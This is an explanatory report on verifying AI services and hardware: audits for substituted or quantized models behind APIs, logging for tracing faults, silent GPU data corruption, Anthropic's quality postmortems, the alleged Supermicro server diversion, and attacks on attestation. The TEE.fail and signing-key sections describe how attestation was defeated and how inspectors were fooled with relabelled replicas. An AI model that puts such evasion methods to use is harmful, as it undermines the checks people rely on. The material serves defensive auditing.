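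The tool is less reliable at identifying which model has replaced the advertised one. Two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that would save a reseller a lot of money. But in four of the 11 cases, the tool matched the service to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini. Some of these may be misidentifications or routing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

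The performance differences are harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of the questions on a medical exam through Google's official service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one account. They asked 55 questions five times each and trained classifiers to recognise each model by features such as the correctness, length and structure of its reasoning. The classifier recognised official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5 97% of the time. Nine of the gateways sold GPT-5. The classifier recognised at least 89% of the answers from each of five gateways as GPT-5, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% of those from the other four.

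A low score may have an innocent cause, because providers choose settings that affect how a model writes, such as how random its answers are, and many add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these effects from those of substituting another model. An auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers is. Legitimate settings tend to shift the improbability of all answers together, so the method first corrects for a general shift and then counts the answers that still look very improbable.

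For 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers also simulated providers that secretly used another model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the method detected at least 69% of such cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. Two older methods detected none in the main comparison after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. One of them, model equality testing, was Zhang and colleagues' second test, so the differences it found in their study may partly reflect settings.

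However, under ordinary settings, *API-TAIL* almost never detected one substitution, in which an earlier Qwen model served by its developer replaced the newer one of the same size. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it for closed models such as GPT-5.

### Why lower precision is hard to detect

A provider can also save money by running the right model at lower precision. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their lower-precision (quantized) versions. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and large and small models from one series with about 80%. Ordinary benchmarks didn't help much either, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2%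 on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at lower precision.

Quantizing a model, which rounds its weights, changes the probability of each token only slightly. Suppose a model continues a sentence with "red" 60% of the time and its quantized version does so 59% of the time. An auditor who knows the 60% figure would need about 15,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Using many different prompts can reduce that number, but honest services also differ slightly. Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of two models, using settings that should remove all randomness, and the answers never matched exactly in 100 prompts.

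Token probabilities reveal more than text does, but they vary between GPU types and software versions, and many providers don't supply them. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities by sending the same restricted question many times and counting the answers. In three test conditions, the results agreed closely with those from real token probabilities.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by mixing models. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a quantized model. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The researchers concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider. *API-TAIL* has since improved detection of occasional substitution, but its tests used different models as substitutes, not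 quantized versions of the same one.

### Proof from the provider

Alternatively, the provider can prove which model it runs, for example through hardware attestation. Like Asad and Grunseid, Cai and colleagues found that the protected mode attestation relies on reduces speed only slightly under a busy load. An H100 lost less than 3% of its throughput with 64 requests at once, but 15% with a single request.

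*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes mathematical proofs that the provider has run the model correctly. Proving every answer would take too much computation, so an auditor sends a few random questions that look like ordinary requests and demands proof only for those. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, the chance that 50 such checks all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it cheats on only 0.1%, the chance rises to about 95%. Both methods also require the provider to cooperate, so customers of a reseller that refuses still have to rely on statistical tests.

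## How would an investigator trace a faulty output to its cause?

The company that runs an AI service can record which model produced each answer and everything else that shaped it, whereas an outside auditor can only infer the model from the answers. If a customer later complains about an output, how far an investigator can trace it depends largely on the company's records.

### What to log with each output

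For one picture from the inspection camera, the log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 June, 14:03:22 | Which changes came before the fault |
| Input | The picture and its hash | Whether the problem was already in the picture |
| Output | "Good", with a scratch score of 0.31 | Whether the model or a later step went wrong |
| Model | Hash of the loaded file | Whether the expected model was running |
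| Configuration | Hash of the settings, such as a rejection threshold of 0.50 | Whether someone changed a setting |
| Retrieval data | None | Which version of a document collection the model could search |
| Software | Versions of the serving software, driver and firmware | Whether an update changed the result |
| Device | Serial numbers of the camera, sensor and accelerator | Whether the faults follow one device |

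The camera has no retrieval data, but many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that operators can update this collection separately from the model, and often do so continuously. A chatbot may therefore answer differently from one day to the next even though its model hash hasn't changed.

The software must compute the model hash from the file it loaded. If it copies the hash from the release notes, the log will look right even when an old file is still in use. The log should also record the input as it reached the model. The camera crops and brightens each picture first, and a fault in that step would be hard to find from the original picture alone. A system that chooses its words at random also needs to log the random seed, or nobody can repeat the calculation.

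Current logs often don't record which device produced an output. Cesarano and Monperrus list requests, outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, response times and errors as the usual contents of a log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a similar list that includes model versions. Neither list includes the hardware used.

Pictures take up most of the storage space. If a camera photographs 20,000 parts a day and each picture is 2 megabytes, the pictures add up to 40 gigabytes a day. The other data, at 300 bytes per entry, adds only about 6 megabytes. A factory might keep the pictures for a month and the rest for years. Keeping only a picture's hash saves space, but then nobody can look at the picture or run the model on it again.

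### A missed scratch

Suppose a factory has eight of these cameras. In mid-June, a customer returns 38 parts with faint scratches that the cameras should have caught. Each part has an engraved number, which the log links to its picture. An engineer could investigate like this:

1. **Output.** The log has "good" for all 38 parts, so the model passed them. This rules out the machine that removes bad parts.
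2. **Input.** The scratches are clearly visible in the stored pictures. This rules out the lens, the lighting and the sensor, as well as damage during shipping.
3. **Device.** The pictures come from all eight cameras in roughly equal numbers, so one bad accelerator is a very unlikely cause.
4. **Time and configuration.** All 38 parts date from after 2 June, when the builder installed a new model and new serving software. The configuration hash did not change, which rules out a different rejection threshold.
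5. **Model hash.** It matches the hash of the new release. This rules out a wrong file and any alteration after release, but the released model may itself be bad.
6. **Software.** The engineer runs the 38 pictures through the old model with the new software, and it rejects 36 of them. The new model with the old software passes all 38. The cause is therefore in the new model.
7. **Build record.** Both models came from the same base model, which worked well before. The new model also misses the scratches at full precision, so quantization is not to blame. But its dataset snapshot has 600 additional photographs.
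8. **Dataset record.** All 600 came from a new labelling contractor. A second person checks them and finds 85 faint scratches labelled "good".

Step 7 requires a link from the model file to the training run that produced it. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, suggests using a unique run ID for this.

With fewer records, the search would have stalled much earlier. Without the pictures, the engineer could have used the dates to connect the fault to the update, but could not have told whether the model or the software caused it. Without the dataset snapshots, the builder could have gone back to the old model but might have made the same mistake in the next one.

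### From the model to its training data

The records show that the model learned from wrongly labelled photographs, but not that those photographs caused the missed scratches, because the new training run also differed in other ways, such as the random order of the photographs.

The model is small, so the builder can test this by training five models with the original labels and five with corrected ones, using a different random order each time. If the first five miss nearly all the scratches and the other five catch nearly all of them, the labels are almost certainly the cause. If the results overlap, the engineer needs to keep looking.

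Retraining a large language model for every suspicious document would cost far too much. Investigators have two cheaper methods, but neither is as conclusive.

The first method is text matching. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens and shows the matching documents within seconds. A match is reliable evidence that the text was in the data, but the document may have little to do with the answer. In the developers' evaluation, the top document scored a little under 2 on average on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. They also warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from many other documents. Text matching also misses paraphrases, and it wouldn't help in cases like the lists of numbers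 that passed on a liking for owls.

The second method estimates influence, meaning how much the probability of an output would change if one training example had been missing or had counted for more. The usual formula is:

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g(example) is the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights, and g(output) is the direction that would make the output more likely. H describes how the training error curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. A large positive result suggests that the example made the output more likely.

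The formula assumes small changes near a settled solution, and large networks often don't satisfy this. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got poor results in most of their tests in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*

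More recent methods do better, but the documents they identify as influential may not contain the claim being traced. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts stated by a model with 8 billion parameters through 160 billion tokens of training text. Their influence method was best at finding examples that changed the model's predictions, while an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. An investigator tracing a false claim may therefore get two different lists of documents. Both are best used to choose which documents to test in a retraining experiment on a smaller model.

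### One bad chip among 400

Now suppose that a company runs a similar model in a data centre with 400 accelerators, which together handle 2 million requests in a day. Of these, 1,200 go wrong. The log includes the accelerator's serial number, so an engineer can count the faults for each one:

| | Requests | Faults | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 5,000 | 360 | 7.2% |
| The other 399 | 1,995,000 | 840 | 0.042% |
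| Total | 2,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.06% |

If the faults were spread evenly, each accelerator would have about three. Even the highest count among the 400 would probably be only eight to ten, so chance cannot explain 360.

Without serial numbers in the log, the engineer would see only that the overall fault rate had risen from about 0.04% to 0.06%. Nothing about the 360 requests themselves would suggest a hardware fault, so the engineer could easily attribute the increase to a batch of harder requests.

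The table still does not prove that the accelerator is defective. It might be the only one with a new driver, or it might be handling one customer's unusually difficult pictures. The engineer can replay the 360 requests on both this accelerator and another one with the same software. If only this accelerator gets some of them wrong, the hardware is the likely cause. Large models run on several chips at once, so their logs have to list every chip involved.

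Milder faults take longer to find. An accelerator that fails on 0.1% of requests would have about five faults in a day, which is within the normal range for a healthy one. After ten days it would stand out, with about 50 faults compared with 21 for a healthy one.

### Silent data corruption

A genuine, unaltered chip can produce wrong results without reporting any error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Such a chip still passes an attestation check.

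Meta (2025) puts the fault rate in its hardware at about one per thousand devices, whereas engineers had reduced random bit errors from causes such as cosmic rays to about one per million. Meta attributes the higher rate to the greater density of silicon in accelerators.

Several figures on silent corruption come from training runs, where companies watch their hardware closely. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta run on 16,000 GPUs that had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption made up 1.4% of those failures, or about one case every eight days. The paper also cites Google, which sees a case every one to two weeks in its clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about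 every eight days.

The rates per GPU-hour in the Meta and ByteDance runs are within a factor of two of each other, which is close for such different systems. But each company can count only the cases it detects, so the true rates are probably higher.

Zheng and colleagues describe how misleading these faults can be. In one case, a GPU made an error while dividing up work inside a model. The program crashed at a later step, and the error message pointed to correct code. In another, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model. Six showed sudden jumps in the training error, at different points, and the others ran normally. A software bug would usually appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected hardware and eventually confirmed a defective GPU. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug in the code before they consider a hardware fault.

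Standard hardware tests are unreliable, so a GPU that passes them may still be defective. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests missed over 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for diagnostic suites. The two figures probably cover different tests and different GPUs.

One reason is that the faults depend on the data. When Lei and colleagues varied the size of the numbers that a GPU with a known fault had to multiply, errors appeared only in certain ranges. Another reason is that the same calculation may fail only rarely. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on the faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Among the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, some failed every time they repeated the workload that had exposed the fault, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions.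 The accelerator with a 7.2% fault rate in the earlier example would be one of the easier ones to find.

Testing a chip on arrival isn't enough either, because many faults develop with age. Only 25% of the confirmed cases at ByteDance appeared in tests before the GPU went into service. Another 40% appeared about a year afterwards.

The best test is therefore to repeat the real work on other hardware. Zheng and colleagues built a system that does this for training:

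1. It divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. With random choices and the order of calculations fixed, the results should be identical to the last bit.
2. It hashes the results where one stage of the model hands over to the next. The first mismatch shows which stage contains the fault. This slows training by only 3%.
3. It repeats the faulty step on the suspect group of GPUs and on a healthy one, compares every layer, and so finds the GPU that produced the first wrong value.

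ByteDance has used the system to resolve 40 incidents. Lei and colleagues instead check calculations during training and repeat suspicious ones when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, which reduces performance by 0.86%. All the faults they detected recurred on the same devices, so a log with serial numbers will eventually show a pattern.

These methods are for training, but the camera builder could use the same idea. It could rerun a random sample of each day's pictures on a reference machine of the same type and check whether the scores match exactly. This would test each accelerator on the kind of data it handles in practice.

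### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company explained why in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Three separate faults had overlapped:

| Fault | Main period | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window |
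| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | The program that picks the next token sometimes lost the most probable one |

TPUs are Google's AI chips, and a compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip.

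The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

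Anthropic discovered all three faults through user complaints. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. It gives few details of how it located the routing error and the misconfiguration, but says that users' specific examples helped to isolate the faults. Two weeks into the investigation, a 9 September update in its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two faults.

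The compiler bug has the best-documented history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision between steps that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit ones. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (numbers of requests processed together), and it could vanish when engineers turned on debugging tools. They first saw it in Haiku 3.5 and then recognised it in complaints about Opus 3. They could never reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

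Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and the company had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the change made that day.

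Better logs would probably have helped more with the routing error than with the compiler bug. An engineer could find short requests on long-context servers by comparing two fields in the log, without reading anyone's conversation. The compiler bug depended on conditions that few logs record, such as the batch size. A model hash would have helped little with the misconfiguration or the compiler bug, because both changed how the system chose tokens but left the model's weights unchanged.

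### Claude Code in 2026

Users complained again in spring 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the models and the servers that ran them were working normally. The company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
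- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the software went on deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. In a later test this lowered scores by 3%, and the company removed it on 20 April.

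As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the decline at first. The deletion bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The company took over a week to confirm the cause.

A log that recorded only the model version would have shown nothing unusual in any of the three cases. The effort setting and the added instruction belong in the configuration hash. To find the deletion bug, an engineer would have to compare the conversation as the user saw it with the text that reached the model.

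A list of intended changes is a poor substitute for such a log. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that executives at first attributed the complaints to deliberate changes announced in the company's public changelog. The deletion bug was unintended, so no changelog would list it. Nolan also reports speculation that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, but customers have no records of their own to check this against.

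### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, in the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its sale
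- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor how it works

Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. These must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider decides what logging is appropriate. The article does not mention hashes or device identity, so a provider could arguably comply with a log that couldn't be used to identify a faulty chip.

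Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The same rule applies to organisations that use the system, for logs they control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late. The new dates are:

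- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. This is 16 months later than first planned.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. This is a year later than first planned.

Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

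The inspection camera would probably not have to keep logs. Under the amended Article 6, a system used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. That would change if the camera also stopped a press when someone's hand was in the way, but the logging duty would then come from the EU's separate machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements reflecting the AI Act's logging articles to those rules by 2 August 2028.

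The *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough for Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the factory, for instance, a worker might put a rejected part back on the line. The scratched part would then reach the customer even though the camera's log was correct.

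The six-month minimum may also be too short for some investigations. If a customer discovers a bad part eight months after inspection, a factory that kept its logs for only six months will no longer have the logs from that inspection.

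## What can a determined tamperer still do?

An investigator with good logs will usually find mislabelled photographs and worn-out GPUs eventually, because nobody is trying to hide them. But people who profit from a false record learn which checks a buyer or inspector makes and prepare for them. Their success depends mostly on what they can access.

| Opponent | What they can reach | What usually holds | What fails |
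|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent seller | The item, until the buyer has it | Switching it on and measuring it; a signed report from the chip; a known publisher's signature on a model | Labels, laser marks, and serial numbers reported by altered firmware |
| Corrupt insider or distributor | Real credentials, shipping records, and colleagues who approve sales | Tests of the item by an outsider; records that another company holds | Records the insider writes; audits the insider arranges |
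| Someone with physical control of the machine | The open server, for as long as they like | Evidence of where the machine is and who guards it | Encrypted memory, and any attestation that relies on it |
| State able to reach the factory | Design files, production, and perhaps the maker's keys | Comparing sample chips with a design that someone else holds; using several suppliers | Every tag and signature from that maker |

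A fraudulent seller has the fewest options, because most safeguards work against this kind of fraud if the buyer uses them before paying. For example, a simple test would have exposed the fake RTX 4090s.

Insiders are harder to stop because their records and signatures are genuine. An insider can write a false first entry in a chip's history or sign a poisoned model, and every later check will pass. The best protection is evidence that the insider doesn't control. The largest known case of AI hardware diversion shows how much can go wrong without it.

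### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors did not name the servers' manufacturer, but Supermicro, a large Californian server maker, has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, though the company itself is not a defendant.

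The accused were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

1. **Orders.** Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
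2. **Shipping.** The servers often went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
3. **Paperwork.** The defendants and Company-1 prepared false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.
4. **Replicas.** They filled the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers with thousands of non-working physical copies. Fortune (2026) adds that they allegedly organised a team on site to set these up, and even arranged its meals.

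Company-1 had become Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer by the fourth quarter of the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in revenue that quarter, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. As the purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. According to the indictment, as described in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

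The indictment alleges that one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 instead of carrying out the audit, according to Scannell's CNN report, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*. Sun sent the auditor photos and videos of the staged servers.

Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect the servers. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked replicas in a rented warehouse. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and the replicas, then repacked everything in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded.

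Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but a court has not yet decided what Liaw and Chang knew or did.

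On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) expanded the case, announcing charges against a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang. The department said some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, and its customers. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), the server maker had put Megaspeed on a compliance hold in late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If so, the hold did not stop Megaspeed from buying through another company.

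Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Shao and Chang are both fugitives.

### What would have exposed the replicas

An inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching one on, because they did not work. The inspector could then have requested a signed report from the server's GPUs and compared their identities with those the manufacturer recorded at the time of sale. According to Intel's documentation for such checks, the Nvidia driver that supplies the evidence must run on the same server as the GPU. An empty case could not produce the report because it has no driver and no key.

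A better-prepared smuggler could get around this check by hiding a working computer in the warehouse that forwards each request to the real server in China. To prevent this, the inspector has to either connect test equipment directly to the server and cut off every other connection, or measure how long the replies take, as in a location check.

These tests take more effort than reading labels. An AI server with eight GPUs can draw ten kilowatts or more, and an ordinary warehouse may not have enough power to run many at once. A customer may also have good reasons to keep new servers in their boxes. But the inspector needs to test only a few servers, as long as nobody else chooses them. A photograph from the customer can't replace a test, because the customer decides what it shows.

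The auditor's independence matters just as much. So that one bribe isn't enough to defeat an audit, a government or manufacturer could send two inspectors from different organisations, wait until they arrive to tell the customer which servers they want to see, and have the equipment send its results straight to a log the customer doesn't control.

### How many items to inspect

Suppose that a share f of the items in a warehouse is false and that an inspector picks items at random. If each check recognises a false item with probability d, then a single check catches one with probability f × d. It fails to do so with probability 1 − fd, and n independent checks all fail with probability (1 − fd)^n. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore:

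1 − (1 − fd)^n

With 1% of items false and a perfect check, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The result gets worse quickly as the check gets weaker:

| Chance that a check recognises a false item (d) | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 77.8% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

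In the last row, the inspector reads only labels, which someone has moved from real servers to replicas. Every label is genuine, so d is zero, and reading all the labels in the warehouse is no better than reading one. If every server there is a replica, f is 100%, and the inspector would discover the scheme by trying to switch on any one of them.

The size of the warehouse matters little. The formula assumes a very large warehouse, so it slightly understates the inspector's chances in a small one. In a warehouse of 1,000 servers with 10 replicas, testing 300 different servers finds at least one replica 97% of the time.

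The assumption of independence is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the customer has bribed the inspector, who then reports nothing, and a 50% chance that the inspector is honest and tests perfectly. On average, a check recognises a false item half the time, so the table would give a 77.8% chance of detection for 300 checks. The true chance is half of 95.1%, or about 48%, and it can't exceed 50% however many items this inspector examines. A second inspector would help more than a larger sample. Similarly, if a test fails against one kind of replica, a larger sample won't help, because the test will fail against every copy.

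Catching one false item is also much easier than finding them all. Finding every replica means testing every server, which is practical only if software can do it over a network. So it matters whether the signed reports can be trusted when an opponent has the machine.

### TEE.fail

Nvidia's GPU protection depends on a confidential virtual machine, which is a type of trusted execution environment (TEE). In a TEE, the processor encrypts a program's memory and signs a statement of what is running. Defenders of these systems have often argued that physical attacks on them need a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier research put the cost at around $170,000.

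In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that it could be done for under $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, report that they used second-hand equipment and that computer hobbyists could do the same. The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the server's owner has. It had three results that matter for tracing:

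- The researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel server processors that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign any statement they liked about what a machine was running.
- They ran GPU programs without any protection and still passed the check for Nvidia's confidential mode.
- They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature that AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this type.

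Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's check without the key inside the GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in their own. The check relied on the Intel processor to authenticate the machine making the request, but the processor's attestations could no longer be trusted. The GPU's signature still showed that a real Nvidia GPU existed somewhere, but not that this GPU was doing the customer's work.

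The consequences therefore depend on who is checking. TEE.fail poses little risk to a company that buys an accelerator and tests it on its own trusted server. For someone who rents a GPU from a stranger over the internet, the report is weak evidence unless they also know who controls the building that houses the GPU.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. When explaining two earlier, related attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption provides limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It therefore did not plan to add those attacks to the public list of vulnerabilities.

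Security expert Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel's position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because that company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. It is much less useful for export controls, where the person holding the machine is the suspect.

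There is no complete fix for processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. They expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Since the disclosure, some services have begun to check whether a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only individual processors on an approved list. In a similar, newer Intel scheme, the cloud provider vouches that it physically owns the machine.

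These measures address who has physical custody of a server, which attestation does not cover. The blockchain research group Flashbots points out that an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* similarly distinguishes the encryption of a running program, the signed statement about that program, and custody of the machine. An approved list covers custody, but it relies on trust in the listed companies, and a corrupt employee at one of them could still open a server.

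### Stolen signing keys

An opponent who steals a maker's signing key can sign malicious software in the maker's name without access to anybody's server. In February 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and later published some of what it took, including two certificates for signing software and their private keys. Within days, security researchers found malicious programs with valid-looking Nvidia signatures.

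Both certificates had already expired, in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because it makes exceptions to keep old hardware working. Microsoft could have blocked everything signed with the two keys, but the news site BleepingComputer noted that this would also have blocked genuine Nvidia drivers. Microsoft advised administrators that they could set their own rules for which Nvidia drivers their machines would load, which left revocation largely to users.

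GitHub, a site for sharing software, handled stolen certificates in a more orderly way. In December 2022, an intruder copied some of its code repositories, which contained three encrypted signing certificates. GitHub found no sign that anyone had used them. It announced the theft at the end of January, released a newly signed version of its desktop program, and revoked the certificates on 2 February 2023, eight weeks after the theft. Several older Mac versions of the program stopped working that day, as did two versions of GitHub's text editor, Atom. Revocation worked because the company knew which certificates the intruder had, could reach its users, and was willing to disable its own genuine programs.

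A signing key is hardest to revoke when the data used to check its signatures is fixed in the hardware. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that blocks altered firmware when a computer starts. The security company Binarly linked the keys to more than 100 MSI products. Each of those machines has a fingerprint of the matching public key fused into its silicon, so MSI could not replace the key with an update.

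Nvidia's attestation system avoids part of this problem because every GPU has its own key, which Nvidia can revoke without affecting the others. But Nvidia first has to learn that someone has extracted a key, and a careful thief who uses it for only one purpose may leave little sign. Theft of the provisioning authority's key would be far worse, because the thief could certify any number of invented GPUs, and revoking the authority's certificate would also invalidate the genuine GPUs that depend on it.

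### A state at the factory

A state that controls a factory can have the maker sign whatever the state likes, so it doesn't need to steal anything. The best-known precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. A customer who checked a machine's origin would have found nothing wrong, because the machine did come from Crypto AG and matched the company's design.

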